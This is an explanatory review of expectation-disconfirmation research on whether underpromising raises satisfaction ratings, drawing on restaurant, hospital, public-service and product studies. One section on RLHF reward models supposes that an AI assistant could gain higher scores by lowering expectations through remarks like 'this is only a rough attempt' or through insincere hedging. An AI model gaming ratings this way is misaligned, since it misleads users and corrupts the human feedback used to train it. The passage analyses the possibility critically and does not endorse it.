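# Lowering User Expectations to Raise Reported Satisfaction

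## How expectations enter a satisfaction rating

A satisfaction rating is a person's report of how pleased they are with something they received, such as a meal, a flight or a chatbot's answer. Ratings partly reflect quality, and firms and researchers often use them to measure it. But people also compare what they got with what they expected, so two people who receive the same thing can rate it differently. A provider can therefore raise its ratings either by improving what it delivers or by lowering what people expect beforehand.

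Suppose two couples walk into a full restaurant together. The host tells one couple to expect a ten-minute wait and the other a thirty-minute wait, and both sit down after twenty. The first couple have waited twice as long as the host promised, while the second feel lucky. In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) described restaurants that deliberately overestimate the wait, and the serving staff he asked always thought this wise. Maister, who was writing for managers of service businesses, summarized the idea as S = P − E, where satisfaction equals perception minus expectation.

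Many providers talk their products up, although that formula alone would favor talking them down. *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* (Habel, Alavi, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of both. Amazon understates its delivery speed so that parcels arrive earlier than customers expect, whereas AT&T's credit card business deliberately raised its customers' expectations, and doctors raise their patients' by hanging diplomas on the wall. Marketing scholars also disagree about whether firms should raise expectations, lower them or match them to actual performance. Habel and colleagues attribute this disagreement to two opposing effects of a high expectation, one that raises the rating and one that lowers it.

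### Oliver's theory

The marketing scholar Richard Oliver developed the standard account of this comparison, expectation-disconfirmation theory, in two papers published in 1977 and 1980. The theory has four parts.

An expectation is what a person predicts, before the experience, that a product, service or answer will be like. Perceived performance is how good the person judges it to have been. That judgment can differ from measured quality, since two people can sit through the same twenty-minute wait and disagree about whether it was long. Disconfirmation is the gap between perceived performance and expectation. It is positive when the experience was better than expected (a pleasant surprise), negative when it was worse, and zero when it matched the prediction. Satisfaction is how pleased the person ends up.

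In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) modeled satisfaction as a function of both expectation and disconfirmation, the difference between what a person expected and what they got. He proposed that satisfaction then affects people's attitudes and their intention to buy. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu inoculation supported the model. In this account, the expectation is a reference point, the standard against which a person judges an outcome a gain or a loss. It also affects satisfaction separately from that comparison, which creates a problem for Maister's formula.

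Researchers measure disconfirmation in two ways. They can ask people for a prediction beforehand and a judgment afterwards and subtract one from the other, or they can ask only afterwards whether the thing was better or worse than expected. Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck (2025), in *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction*, pooled the results of 168 studies, and in their appendix on disconfirmation scales they count 125 that asked the question directly. One restaurant questionnaire, for example, had guests rate the receptionist from "much worse" to "much better" than expected. The direct question captures the comparison as the person feels it, but it relies on memory, and people who have just had a good meal may wrongly recall having expected one.

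An old objection to the theory is that a diner who expects a dreadful meal and gets one experiences no disconfirmation, yet isn't satisfied. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry on a reference site for information systems researchers, traces a major debate in marketing to this problem. Some researchers responded by replacing predictions with other standards of comparison, such as desires, ideals or fairness. A simpler repair is to let perceived performance affect satisfaction directly, in addition to the gap between performance and expectations, so that a bad meal gets a poor rating even when the diner expected it.

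### Contrast and assimilation

Contrast is the tendency to judge an experience by its distance from the expectation. The restaurant host relies on this tendency. Under contrast, a low expectation raises the rating because the same experience exceeds it by more.

Assimilation is the tendency to perceive what one expected, so a low expectation makes the experience seem worse and lowers the rating. Habel and colleagues compare this to a placebo and attribute it to people's habit of looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A guest with high hopes for a restaurant notices the attentive waiter and the good bread. By the same reasoning, a guest who has read complaints about slow service notices each minute between courses.

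Both effects can occur in the same person during the same meal, because assimilation changes how good the meal seems and contrast changes how highly the person then rates it.

Which effect prevails should depend on how closely the person examines the experience. Habel and colleagues argue that expectations affect perception less when people have both the means and the motivation to evaluate an experience piece by piece, rather than fall back on what they already thought. Their studies of a cinema, a simulated restaurant visit and an airline broadly support this. A diner can easily time the wait for a table, but a client has much more trouble judging legal advice, so the lawyer's apparent confidence, or lack of it, can influence the client's opinion more.

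The size of the gap between expectations and performance may matter too. Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, found that people could rate a product worse when it fell very far short of high expectations than when it fell somewhat less short. Apparently, high expectations make a product seem closer to what was promised only if the gap is not too large.

### A simple model

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off. It is not meant to describe any real group of customers.

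Let Q be the true quality of the thing and E the person's expectation, both on the same scale. Perceived performance P starts at the truth and moves some way toward the expectation:

P = Q + k(E − Q)

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of assimilation. At k = 0 the person perceives the thing exactly as it is. At k = 1 the person perceives exactly what they expected, whatever happened. Satisfaction S then has two ingredients, perceived performance with a weight a and disconfirmation with a weight b:

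S = a·P + b·(P − E)

To find the effect of the expectation, substitute the expression for P and collect the terms that contain E:

S = (a + b)(1 − k)·Q + [a·k − b(1 − k)]·E

The square bracket holds the answer. Lowering E by one point makes the thing seem k points worse, which costs a·k in satisfaction. It also widens the gap in the provider's favour. The gap grows by only 1 − k, because perception has followed the expectation part of the way down, so the gain is b(1 − k). Lowering the expectation raises satisfaction only when

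b(1 − k) > a·k

which is the same as saying that k must be smaller than b/(a + b). When the two weights are equal, the threshold is k = 0.5.

The table gives the results for a true quality of 6 and a = b = 0.5, with an inflated expectation of 8, an accurate one of 6 and a deflated one of 5.

| Assimilation (k) | Expectation (E) | Perceived performance (P) | Disconfirmation (P − E) | Satisfaction (S) |
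|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.8 | +0.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 7.2 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5.4 | +0.4 | 2.9 |

The product is identical in all six rows. Cutting the expectation from 8 to 5 raises satisfaction from 2.4 to 3.3 when assimilation is weak, but lowers it from 3.2 to 2.9 when assimilation is strong. Exceeding expectations doesn't guarantee a higher rating. At k = 0.6, the person who expected a 5 reports a pleasant surprise, a disconfirmation of +0.4, but is still less satisfied than the disappointed person who expected an 8.

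Maister's formula is the special case in which a is 0 and b is 1. Perceived performance then has no weight of its own, so the right-hand side of the threshold disappears and lowering expectations helps at any k below 1. Leaving out the separate weight on performance therefore makes the advice to underpromise always seem sound.

The model keeps k fixed, though Anderson's result suggests that assimilation weakens when the gap is wide. It also assumes that the person has the experience, but a discouraging forecast sends some people elsewhere, and they never leave a rating. Habel and colleagues raise a related concern about their cinema sample, which included only people who had decided to see the film and so probably thought well of it in advance.

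### What will happen and what should happen

Someone who says "I expected better" may mean that their prediction was wrong or that they were owed something better. In *Personality traits in citizen expectations towards public services*, Hjortskov (2020) distinguishes between "will" expectations, which are neutral forecasts, and "should" expectations, which are views about how things ought to be, rooted in personal norms and values.

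Marketing researchers have defined expectations in several ways. For *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service*, Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman (1993) held sixteen focus groups with customers of insurers, hotels, repair firms and truck rental companies. Their model has three levels of expectation: what service a customer predicts, what they desire, and what they would accept as adequate. They call the range between adequate and desired service the zone of tolerance. In their model, bad weather or a sudden rush of customers affects the adequate level but not the desired level, which fits the way people put up with a slow taxi in a snowstorm.

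The two kinds of expectation seem to act differently. *A Dynamic Process Model of Service Quality* (Boulding, Kalra and colleagues, 1993) found that "will" expectations (predictions) and "should" expectations (beliefs about what one is owed) had opposing effects on customers' perceptions of service quality. In *Everything Is Relative* (Favero and Kim, 2021), a survey experiment on imagined public services with 972 US residents, people with higher "should" expectations were markedly less satisfied. A plausible reading is that "will" expectations work through both contrast and assimilation, whereas "should" expectations work mostly as a standard the service has to meet.

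Someone who wants better ratings can therefore try to lower either the prediction or the standard. Telling passengers "Your flight will probably leave late" lowers their prediction, but they may still think that flights should leave on time. Telling them "Nobody gets legroom at this price" is meant to lower their standard instead. A provider can even lower the standard after the work is done, by calling the result good for a first draft. Dishonesty about a standard is harder to detect, because the person proposing it has made no prediction that someone could later check against what happened. From here on, "expectation" means the prediction unless otherwise noted.

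### Correcting an expectation and underpromising

Lowering an expectation is not in itself deceptive. In the table, the cut from 8 to 6 corrects a false belief, while the cut from 6 to 5 replaces a true belief with a false one. With k at 0.2, satisfaction rises by 0.3 for every point of expectation removed in either cut, so an observer who sees only the ratings go up cannot tell which kind of cut caused the increase.

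Real providers rarely know Q in advance, so underpromising means predicting a worse result than they believe likely. Suppose a builder says a kitchen will take six weeks and finishes it in five. He underpromised if he expected it to take five, but made an ordinary forecasting error if he expected six. The customer hears the same estimate and gets the same kitchen in both cases. Hedging, which means weakening a claim with wording such as "I think" or "this may be wrong", raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the wording is the same whether or not the doubt is real.

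The two kinds of cut can also affect ratings differently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in their prospect theory that people feel a loss relative to their reference point more strongly than a gain of equal size. Suppose that in the model a shortfall counts twice as much as a surplus, so that b is 1 when the thing falls below expectation and 0.5 when it rises above. With k at 0.6, an expectation of 8 now gives a satisfaction of 2.8, an expectation of 6 gives 3.0, and an expectation of 5 gives 2.9. Correcting the inflated expectation to the accurate 6 therefore raises the rating, but lowering it further reduces the rating.

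With these weights, that pattern holds only when k is between one half and two thirds, but it is still a reason to interpret evidence carefully. A study showing that patients or passengers became happier after someone corrected their unrealistic hopes does not establish that an overly gloomy forecast would have made them happier still.

### How ratings train an AI assistant

For a restaurant, a rating is feedback that a manager may or may not act on. For an AI assistant it can be part of the machinery that shapes the product. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better, or they collect approving and disapproving clicks from users. They then train a reward model, which is a separate model that learns from these human judgments to score answers. In a common version it gives each answer a number r, and the estimated chance that a person prefers answer A to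 answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that equal scores mean even odds and a large lead means near certainty. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the choices people actually made. The developer next has the assistant write a great many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

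In the notation above, the judgments used to train a reward model are reports of S, not Q. When people cannot easily check an answer, their score reflects how good it seemed and anything that influenced that impression. In the restaurant, one person quotes the wait and others cook the meal, but a single reply from an assistant can contain both the work and an opening remark that sets expectations for it, such as "this is only a rough attempt".

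Whether remarks that lower expectations earn higher scores depends on who is rating and how closely they check. Three claims each need their own evidence: that people rate a result more kindly when they were promised less, that a training process rewards an assistant for promising less, and that an actual assistant has learned to do so.

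## Product tests and service surveys on low expectations

To test whether low expectations raise ratings, an experimenter has to give everyone the same product or service and vary only what they are told about it beforehand. An ordinary survey can't isolate the effect of expectations. People expect more of good restaurants than of bad ones, and they are usually right, so high expectations and high satisfaction go together even if neither affects the other.

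### Pens and a tape recorder

Richard Cardozo ran one of the first such experiments, *An Experimental Study of Customer Effort, Expectation, and Satisfaction* (1965). One group of students looked through a catalog of mostly expensive ballpoint pens and another looked through a catalog of cheap ones, but everyone then received the same cheap pen. The students who had seen the expensive pens rated it lower, which is a contrast effect. Cardozo also varied how much work the students had to do to get the pen, and those who had worked harder liked it more.

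The expensive catalog raised what students expected of their pen, but it also showed them better pens they might have had, which alone could make a cheap one less satisfying. Mackoy (1994), in *Parallel Processing of Satisfaction Formation*, studied voters in the 1992 US presidential election and found that rejected alternatives continued to affect their satisfaction. Voters' satisfaction also depended more on what they had wanted than on what they had predicted. Some of Cardozo's effect may therefore be regret about the other pens.

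Olshavsky and Miller got the opposite result in *Consumer Expectations, Product Performance, and Perceived Product Quality* (1972). People read either a flattering or a discouraging description of a reel-to-reel tape recorder and then tried either a good recorder or a poor one, with a separate group for each of the four combinations. Overstating the quality led to better ratings and understating it led to worse ones, so assimilation occurred in both directions. The worse ratings after understatement are the more useful result here because they come from a direct test of underpromising.

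In 1973, Anderson also tested ballpoint pens, but with more than two levels of expectation. Different groups read descriptions of the same pen that ranged from far too harsh, through accurate, to far too flattering. He was testing four theories. Assimilation predicts that ratings rise steadily as the description becomes more favorable, and contrast predicts that they fall. Generalized negativity predicts that any mismatch lowers ratings, even when the product is better than expected. Assimilation-contrast predicts that people shift their judgment toward a claim that is close enough to the truth to be believable and away from one that isn't.

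The fourth theory fitted the results best. Ratings rose as the descriptions became more flattering, then dropped for the most extravagant one. Modest overstatement helped because the pen still seemed to readers to match its description, but gross exaggeration drew attention to its faults.

Cardozo and Anderson both used ballpoint pens, so the kind of product can't explain why their results differ. The difference might come from how they set expectations. Cardozo's students learned about other pens, while Anderson's read a description of the pen they were about to hold and so knew what to look for in it.

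### Flu shots, a plant and a video disc player

In the flu study that supported his theory, *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver measured people's expectations of the inoculation beforehand, without trying to change them, and their satisfaction afterwards. Satisfaction rose with disconfirmation, but it also rose with the expectation itself. Oliver's explanation was that the expectation gives a person a starting opinion, and a good or bad surprise then raises or lowers it. On this account, a low expectation makes a pleasant surprise more likely but also lowers the starting opinion. The study can't show which effect is larger. People who thought well of the shot in advance may simply have trusted their doctors more.

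In *An Investigation into the Determinants of Customer Satisfaction* (1982), Churchill and Surprenant manipulated expectations in two experiments, one with a chrysanthemum and one with a video disc player, then a new machine for watching films. Each experiment combined three levels of expectation with three levels of actual performance. For the plant, expectation, perceived performance and disconfirmation all affected satisfaction, as the standard theory predicts. For the disc player, only performance did. People noticed that the player was better or worse than they had expected, but this didn't affect how satisfied they said they were.

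It isn't obvious why. Perhaps a fuzzy picture annoys people however little they expected, though a wilting plant would seem just as easy to notice. A later laboratory experiment, *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (1988), built on the same model and found that performance affects satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. The disc player may be an extreme case of this direct effect.

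The web appendix to Schiebler and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, lists correlations for these and many other studies. A correlation of 1 means two things rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. When an experimenter has assigned expectations at random, a negative correlation between expectation and satisfaction suggests that contrast outweighed assimilation, and a positive one suggests the reverse. The table compares Churchill and Surprenant with two other sets of experiments. Ross and Kraft (1983) tested goods in a laboratory. Oliver and Burke (1999), in *Expectation Processes in Satisfaction Formation*, had diners read realistic reviews before eating at a restaurant that was new to them.

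| Experiment | People | Expectation and satisfaction | Expectation and perceived performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Kraft, first | 160 | −.16 | not listed |
| Ross and Kraft, second | 160 | −.22 | not listed |
| Churchill and Surprenant, first | 126 | .09 | .04 |
| Churchill and Surprenant, second | 180 | .18 | .00 |
| Oliver and Burke | 78 | .39 | .44 |

Only Ross and Kraft's results favor lowering expectations, and their effect is small. A correlation of −.22 means expectation accounts for about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. Oliver and Burke's diners showed clear assimilation, in that those who expected more thought the meal was better and were happier with it. In both of Churchill and Surprenant's experiments, actual quality mattered more than expectation. Perceived performance correlated with satisfaction at .23 and .45.

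Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, pooled the published studies and found that assimilation was the stronger pattern overall, meaning that people's satisfaction ratings lean toward what they expected. But the pool includes many ordinary surveys, in which people may have expected more because the product or service really was better. In Schiebler's own experiment, reported in the same dissertation, expectations had no effect on satisfaction, which depended entirely on product performance.

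### A cinema, a restaurant video and an airline

Habel and colleagues tested their idea that close examination weakens assimilation with three studies in *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?*.

Their first study followed 327 cinema customers, who said before the film how good they expected it to be and rated it online afterwards. Customers who expected more perceived a better film (coefficient .27), and perceiving a better film made them more satisfied (.79). Among people who perceived the film as equally good, those who had expected more were slightly less satisfied (−.08). The study found a contrast effect, but assimilation easily outweighed it. In the model from the previous section, these figures put the threshold at roughly k = 0.1, while the filmgoers' k was nearer 0.27.

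The effect of expectation on satisfaction varied with the kind of customer. The researchers asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "I pay a lot of attention to whether things are good or bad". The total effect was .62 among those at the bottom of that seven-point scale and −.07 at the top, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also asked how actively and accurately people had followed this particular film. The effect clearly reversed only on this measure, reaching −.17 for the most attentive viewers. That result is shaky, because people follow a film more closely when they are enjoying it, and scores on this measure did rise with satisfaction.

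The second study was an experiment, so it is better evidence about cause. Habel and colleagues showed 129 people online reviews that either praised or criticized the competence of a restaurant's staff. Everyone then watched the same video, just under two minutes long, of a waitress serving two guests. Half were told to watch carefully and got a 15-second pause to think. The other half had to count how often the guests made eye contact, which left them little attention for the waitress.

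Good reviews made the service look better to distracted viewers but not to careful ones, to whom it looked, if anything, worse. At the same level of perceived service, people who had read good reviews were also less satisfied, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

The paper does not add these effects together, but summing its coefficients shows that people who had read the critical reviews were more satisfied in both groups, by about 0.2 points among the distracted and 0.65 among the careful. So the experiment gives some support to lowering expectations, whereas the cinema survey suggests it would usually reduce satisfaction. Part of the difference may come from the task. Someone watching strangers being served isn't hungry, paying the bill or giving up an evening, and may find it easier to judge the service as a critic would.

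The airline study had by far the most people, 3,704 customers of a large European carrier, but it did not measure satisfaction. The researchers compared expectations before a flight with the change in each customer's spending over the following year. Among customers who said they had put almost no effort into judging the flight, those with higher expectations went on to spend more. Among the rest, expectations had no reliable effect. High expectations did not significantly reduce spending at any level of effort, though the reduction was close to significant among customers who had put in the most effort (p = .055). The study therefore offers little evidence that an airline could increase spending by lowering expectations.

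### Asking people what they expect

The cinema and the airline both questioned customers in advance, and doing so can change the answers they give later. In *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience* (Ofir and Simonson, 2007), shoppers who stated their expectations before entering a store rated the visit lower than shoppers who were not asked. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect*, it made no difference whether the question was about general satisfaction or something specific, such as how polite the employees would be.

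Ofir and Simonson concluded that stating an expectation makes people look for faults. This effect is neither contrast nor assimilation, because the researchers did not tell shoppers that the store would be good or bad, so the shoppers had no reason to expect more or less than the control group did. In the last study, some shoppers said what they expected of the next visit and others evaluated the store's past performance. The two groups gave much the same answers, but after shopping, those who had stated an expectation became more critical, while those who had evaluated the past tended to become kinder.

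A follow-up did produce a contrast effect. Shoppers first rated a well-regarded company, a poorly regarded company or the supermarket itself. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that those who had just rated the poorly regarded company gave the supermarket the highest marks. The contrast came from thinking about a worse company, without anyone lowering their expectations of the supermarket.

Low expectations may also reduce fault-finding. In *The Effect of Expecting to Evaluate on Quality and Satisfaction Evaluations*, Simonson and Ofir (2000) found that buyers who knew in advance that they would have to evaluate a product or service concentrated on its negative aspects unless they began with low expectations. A warning about poor quality, such as "some rooms are small", prompts guests to inspect the room, which should lower the rating, but it may also make them less severe about what they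 find. The two studies don't show which effect would be larger.

*There's No I in Expectations* (2019) combined laboratory and field studies with millions of online reviews. It found that people who considered their expectations when looking back on an experience, such as a trip or a meal, became less likely to recommend it. Asking "How did we compare with your expectations?" on a feedback form may therefore lower the scores.

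### Streets, schools and city hall

Public services are a useful test because everyone in a city gets the same street sweepers, and residents who expect little can't easily go elsewhere.

Gregg Van Ryzin brought Oliver's expectancy disconfirmation theory to the study of citizen satisfaction with a telephone survey in 2004. The survey strongly supported the theory, and he repeated the test in *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government*. In England, Oliver James studied residents' satisfaction with local services and found signs of a contrast effect, in which people who expected more were less satisfied with the same level of performance.

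Van Ryzin then ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which people read a statement that raised or lowered their expectations of a city's street cleaning, then saw photographs of cleaner or dirtier streets. Chen, Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment in Hong Kong in 2017 and Shenzhen in 2021, and their results, reported in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction"*, supported the original findings. This is good evidence that people in quite different political systems compare services with their expectations. But a mayor wouldn't necessarily become more popular by lowering expectations, because the theory also allows expectations to affect satisfaction in other ways.

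Schiebler and colleagues' appendix lists positive correlations between expectation and satisfaction in three replications by Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017), at .12, .22 and .39. The correlations between performance and satisfaction were .34, .83 and .41. People who expected more tended to be slightly more satisfied, but satisfaction was more strongly related to how good people thought the services were.

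In surveys of real services, satisfaction also correlates more strongly with performance than with expectations, but the correlation with expectations varies widely. Morgeson (2013) surveyed 1,450 Americans about federal government services and found that satisfaction had a correlation of .54 with expectations, .86 with performance and .83 with disconfirmation. Hjortskov (2019), with about 10,500 respondents, found correlations of .04 with expectations and .34 with performance. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Morgeson used a single survey, so people reported their expectations when they already knew what the service was like. Hjortskov used a panel, which questioned the same people repeatedly. Expectations measured before the experience may predict very little of people's satisfaction.

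People's general opinion of a government also complicates survey results. Favero, Walker and Zhang (2025), in *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction*, followed 654 Hong Kong residents through four survey rounds and found their attitudes about satisfaction relatively stable. Someone who distrusts the city will predict bad service and report bad service year after year. In a single survey this looks like assimilation, even if the prediction had no influence on the report.

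### "Better than expected" and "satisfied"

Most studies measure disconfirmation with the direct question, but people also say "it was better than I expected" to mean "I liked it". If they hear both the disconfirmation and satisfaction questions as requests for a general verdict, their answers will agree even if they never compared anything with an expectation.

Direct ratings of disconfirmation, meaning how much worse or better something was than expected, correlate suspiciously strongly with satisfaction. The appendix gives an average correlation of .59 for questions that cover the full range from worse to better, and .64 for other direct questions, many of which cover only part of it. These averages don't differ significantly, so the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the strong correlation. Some individual studies reach .88 or .89, about what one would expect from asking the same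 question twice. Schiebler concluded that disconfirmation and satisfaction are not clearly distinct in the data.

Some questionnaires make the overlap worse. One study of how an airline handled complaints counted "I was treated like royalty during the service recovery process" as a measure of disconfirmation, even though the statement doesn't mention expectations.

The correlation between expectation and disconfirmation is another sign that the direct question does not measure the gap it is supposed to. The more a person expects, the less room there is for a pleasant surprise, so the two should be negatively correlated. In the second of Churchill and Surprenant's experiments they were, at −.19, but in Morgeson's survey the correlation was +.54. Brill, Munoz and Miller (2019) surveyed 244 users of digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa and found a correlation of +.83, along with +.84 between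 disconfirmation and satisfaction. It seems more likely that people who liked their assistant gave high answers to everything than that the users who had expected the most were also the most pleasantly surprised.

Subtracting an earlier prediction from a later judgment doesn't require people to remember what they expected, as the direct question does, but it creates other problems. Someone who predicts a 7 on a seven-point scale has no way to record that the meal was better than expected. The difference is also calculated partly from perceived performance, so it will tend to correlate with satisfaction even if expectations have no effect. The method also requires asking people for predictions, which Ofir and Simonson showed can lower their later ratings.

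A better approach is to treat expectation and performance as separate variables and estimate satisfaction at each combination of the two, as Schiebler did in his experiment using polynomial regression. Assigning expectations at random and comparing the ratings directly, as Olshavsky and Miller did, is better still. A study that reports only a strong link between disconfirmation and satisfaction provides almost no evidence about whether a provider should promise less.

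### When low expectations help

The cinema and restaurant studies suggest that the most important factor is how closely people examine what they got. In its summary of *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?*, Habel's business school advises managers to underpromise only if customers can easily tell whether the firm kept its promise. For example, customers can easily check whether a delivery came on time, but they may struggle to judge whether a consultant's strategy is as good as promised.

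By the same logic, a firm that already has a bad reputation benefits from close inspection, because inspection stops customers from seeing only the faults they expected. Habel and colleagues suggest giving these customers concrete goals for each stage of the service and asking them to rate it as they go. A firm with a good reputation should do the reverse and keep the service so smooth that customers don't stop to evaluate it, which is commercially sensible but a little cynical.

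The size of the gap between description and product also matters. Anderson showed that wildly exaggerated praise can backfire, which is a reason to lower wildly inflated expectations. It is much less clear whether extremely low expectations raise ratings. In theory, a product that is far better than its description should benefit from the contrast. But the modest understatement a cautious provider would use falls in the range where people tend to see what they were told to see.

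The subject of the expectation may also matter. Cardozo's catalog and the poorly regarded company both gave people something else to compare with, and both produced contrast. Oliver and Burke's reviews described the meal people were about to eat, and produced assimilation. If this pattern holds, a provider would do better to mention a worse competitor than to disparage its own product. But the pattern rests on a few studies that differ in many other ways, and Habel's restaurant reviews don't fit it neatly.

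Finally, part of any gain in ratings may come from how people interpret the words on the scale. People adjust words like "excellent" to the kind of thing they are rating, so a diner can call a roadside burger excellent and a restaurant's steak good without preferring the burger. Low expectations can therefore raise a rating without anyone enjoying the product more. Questions with fixed units, such as how much a person would pay or how many minutes they waited, are less prone to this effect.

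## Inflated waiting times and padded schedules

Both customers and researchers can easily time a wait, so underpromising about waits should be easy to detect and likely to work. Researchers have checked the times quoted by restaurants, a phone company, a hospital and the airlines.

### What hosts tell the people waiting

*Influencing audience satisfaction by manipulating expectations* (Shepperd, Sweeny and Cherry, 2007) reports four studies of whether service staff overstate waits, and why. For the first, the researchers phoned the customer service line of a regional phone company on 20 different days. When all the lines were busy, a recording estimated the wait. The estimates averaged 252 seconds and the actual waits 220, and 17 of the 20 estimates were too long. This could have been unintentional, because callers who give up shorten the queue for everyone behind them. The researchers suspected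 that the company knew how many callers give up and could have corrected for it. But an overestimate alone doesn't show that it was deliberate, and this is also true when an AI agent forecasts more time than its work takes.

The researchers then watched hostesses at four chain restaurants in Florida and timed the waits of 96 parties. The hostesses quoted 41.9 minutes on average, and the parties waited 37.1. The quote was too long in 67 cases, too short in 25 and exactly right in four. Three of the hostesses consistently overestimated. The fourth tended to underestimate, quoting about 22 minutes for waits of about 24, perhaps because she didn't want people to leave.

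To find out whether staff did this on purpose, the researchers questioned 20 employees of another restaurant. Eighteen admitted to deliberately overestimating a wait, and none to deliberately underestimating one. Eight said a manager had advised them to overestimate. Of the 17 who gave a reason, seven mentioned customers' feelings, and six of those wanted to avoid anger rather than please customers, with one writing that "people get mad if you underestimate."

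In the last study, 42 hosts and hostesses imagined a couple asking how long they would wait for a table on a Saturday night, when the average wait was 20 minutes and the range was 10 to 30. The hosts said they would quote 24 minutes on average. Twenty-six would quote more than 20 minutes, twelve exactly 20, and four less. If waits are spread evenly over that range, a quote of 20 minutes is too short for half the parties, and a quote of 24 is too short for 30% of them.

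The hosts also predicted how the couple would feel about the restaurant if their table came ten minutes earlier or later than expected. On a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral, they predicted 7.5 for the early table and 4.0 for the late one, so they thought an early table would please the couple more than a late one would annoy them. Two hosts disagreed and predicted that an early table would make the couple angry or upset because they would feel manipulated.

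All four studies measured what staff do, say and believe, and none included responses from customers, so they don't show that the couple would be happier. Hosts' beliefs are some evidence because hosts watch people's faces all evening, but they see the reactions only of customers who stayed.

### How surprises feel

Shepperd had already studied the customer's side of the question outside restaurants. *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes* (Shepperd and McNulty, 2002) tested contrast against the idea that people dislike being wrong, so any outcome, even a good one, feels worse when it is unexpected.

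In the first experiment, 53 students read about someone who predicted an exam grade and then received one, and they rated how happy that person would be. In the second, 24 students ranked four combinations of expected and actual pay raises. They ranked expecting $1,000 and getting $1,500 above expecting $1,500 and getting it. All of them ranked expecting $1,500 and getting $1,000 last, although the raise was the same size as in expecting $1,000 and getting it.

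The third experiment measured real feelings instead of guesses about them. An experimenter in a white coat told 90 students about a fictitious enzyme deficiency that supposedly leads to serious pancreatic disease. Some heard that students rarely have it, and others that at least one person in the room probably did. Everyone held a test strip under the tongue, waited several minutes, then opened an envelope with a made-up result. They rated their mood on a scale from 6 to 42.

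| Outcome | Expected the better outcome | Expected the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined grade of A (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Imagined grade of C (1 to 7) | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Test result: healthy (6 to 42) | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| Test result: deficient (6 to 42) | 20.1 | 23.3 |

In every row, people who had expected less felt better, which is a contrast effect. But the result itself mattered far more. Being healthy rather than deficient raised mood by about 13 points, while having expected the worse result raised it by about 3.

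The students also rated their mood only before they heard how likely the deficiency was and after they opened the envelope, so the experiment did not measure any distress in between, when half of them believed they were probably ill. A diner who is told the wait will be forty minutes is similarly disappointed for a while before any pleasant surprise.

People seem to use the same tactic on themselves. Shepperd and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students' estimates of their exam scores turned from accurate to pessimistic moments before they learned the result. Kopalle and Lehmann (2001) proposed that consumers strategically lower their expectations so that they will be more satisfied later. They predicted that people who react most strongly to good and bad surprises would expect less, and that perfectionists would expect more. A laboratory experiment and a field study both fitted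 these predictions. A provider therefore has less to gain from lowering expectations than it might seem, since the customers who would most enjoy a pleasant surprise have already lowered their own.

Kopalle and Lehmann also found preliminary evidence that, after buying a product, people judge it against an "as-if" expectation that matches neither what they predicted nor what they thought they deserved. If so, a customer can fully believe a pessimistic forecast and still judge the result by a different standard.

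### An emergency department that padded its quotes

One field experiment both varied the waiting times quoted to patients and measured their satisfaction. In *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) built a program that predicted each patient's wait at an urban hospital. Some patients heard the median prediction, which is too short about half the time. Others heard the 70th percentile, which is long enough about 70% of the time, or the 90th.

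According to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*, patients who heard any wait-time estimate were 21% more satisfied on average. But the median estimate had no effect. Both longer estimates raised satisfaction, and the 70th percentile raised it most.

Ansari and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A long wait estimate disappoints patients when they hear it and while they wait, but it also makes the wait less likely to exceed the estimate. The researchers expected a late call to displease patients more than an early one would please them. Consistent with this, DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients’ Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times* (2021) reports that, among patients who waited equally long, those given too short an estimate were less satisfied than those given too long an estimate.

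This is the strongest evidence so far that underpromising can raise a rating. The patients and their waits were real, and the moderately padded quote earned higher ratings than the unpadded one. The hospital also had a reason to care about the rating itself, because Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals partly according to the scores patients give them.

Whether the padded quote was dishonest depends on its wording. If 90 minutes is the 70th-percentile wait, the hospital can truthfully say "Most patients like you are seen within 90 minutes," but "You will wait 90 minutes" is a prediction it doesn't believe.

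### Keeping a promise and exceeding it

Behavioral scientists Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley found almost none of the expected reward for exceeding a promise. In the experiment that Chicago Booth describes, 60 students could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, but didn't have time to solve them all. Each had a partner who promised to solve ten. Following secret instructions from the researchers, the partners solved five, ten or fifteen.

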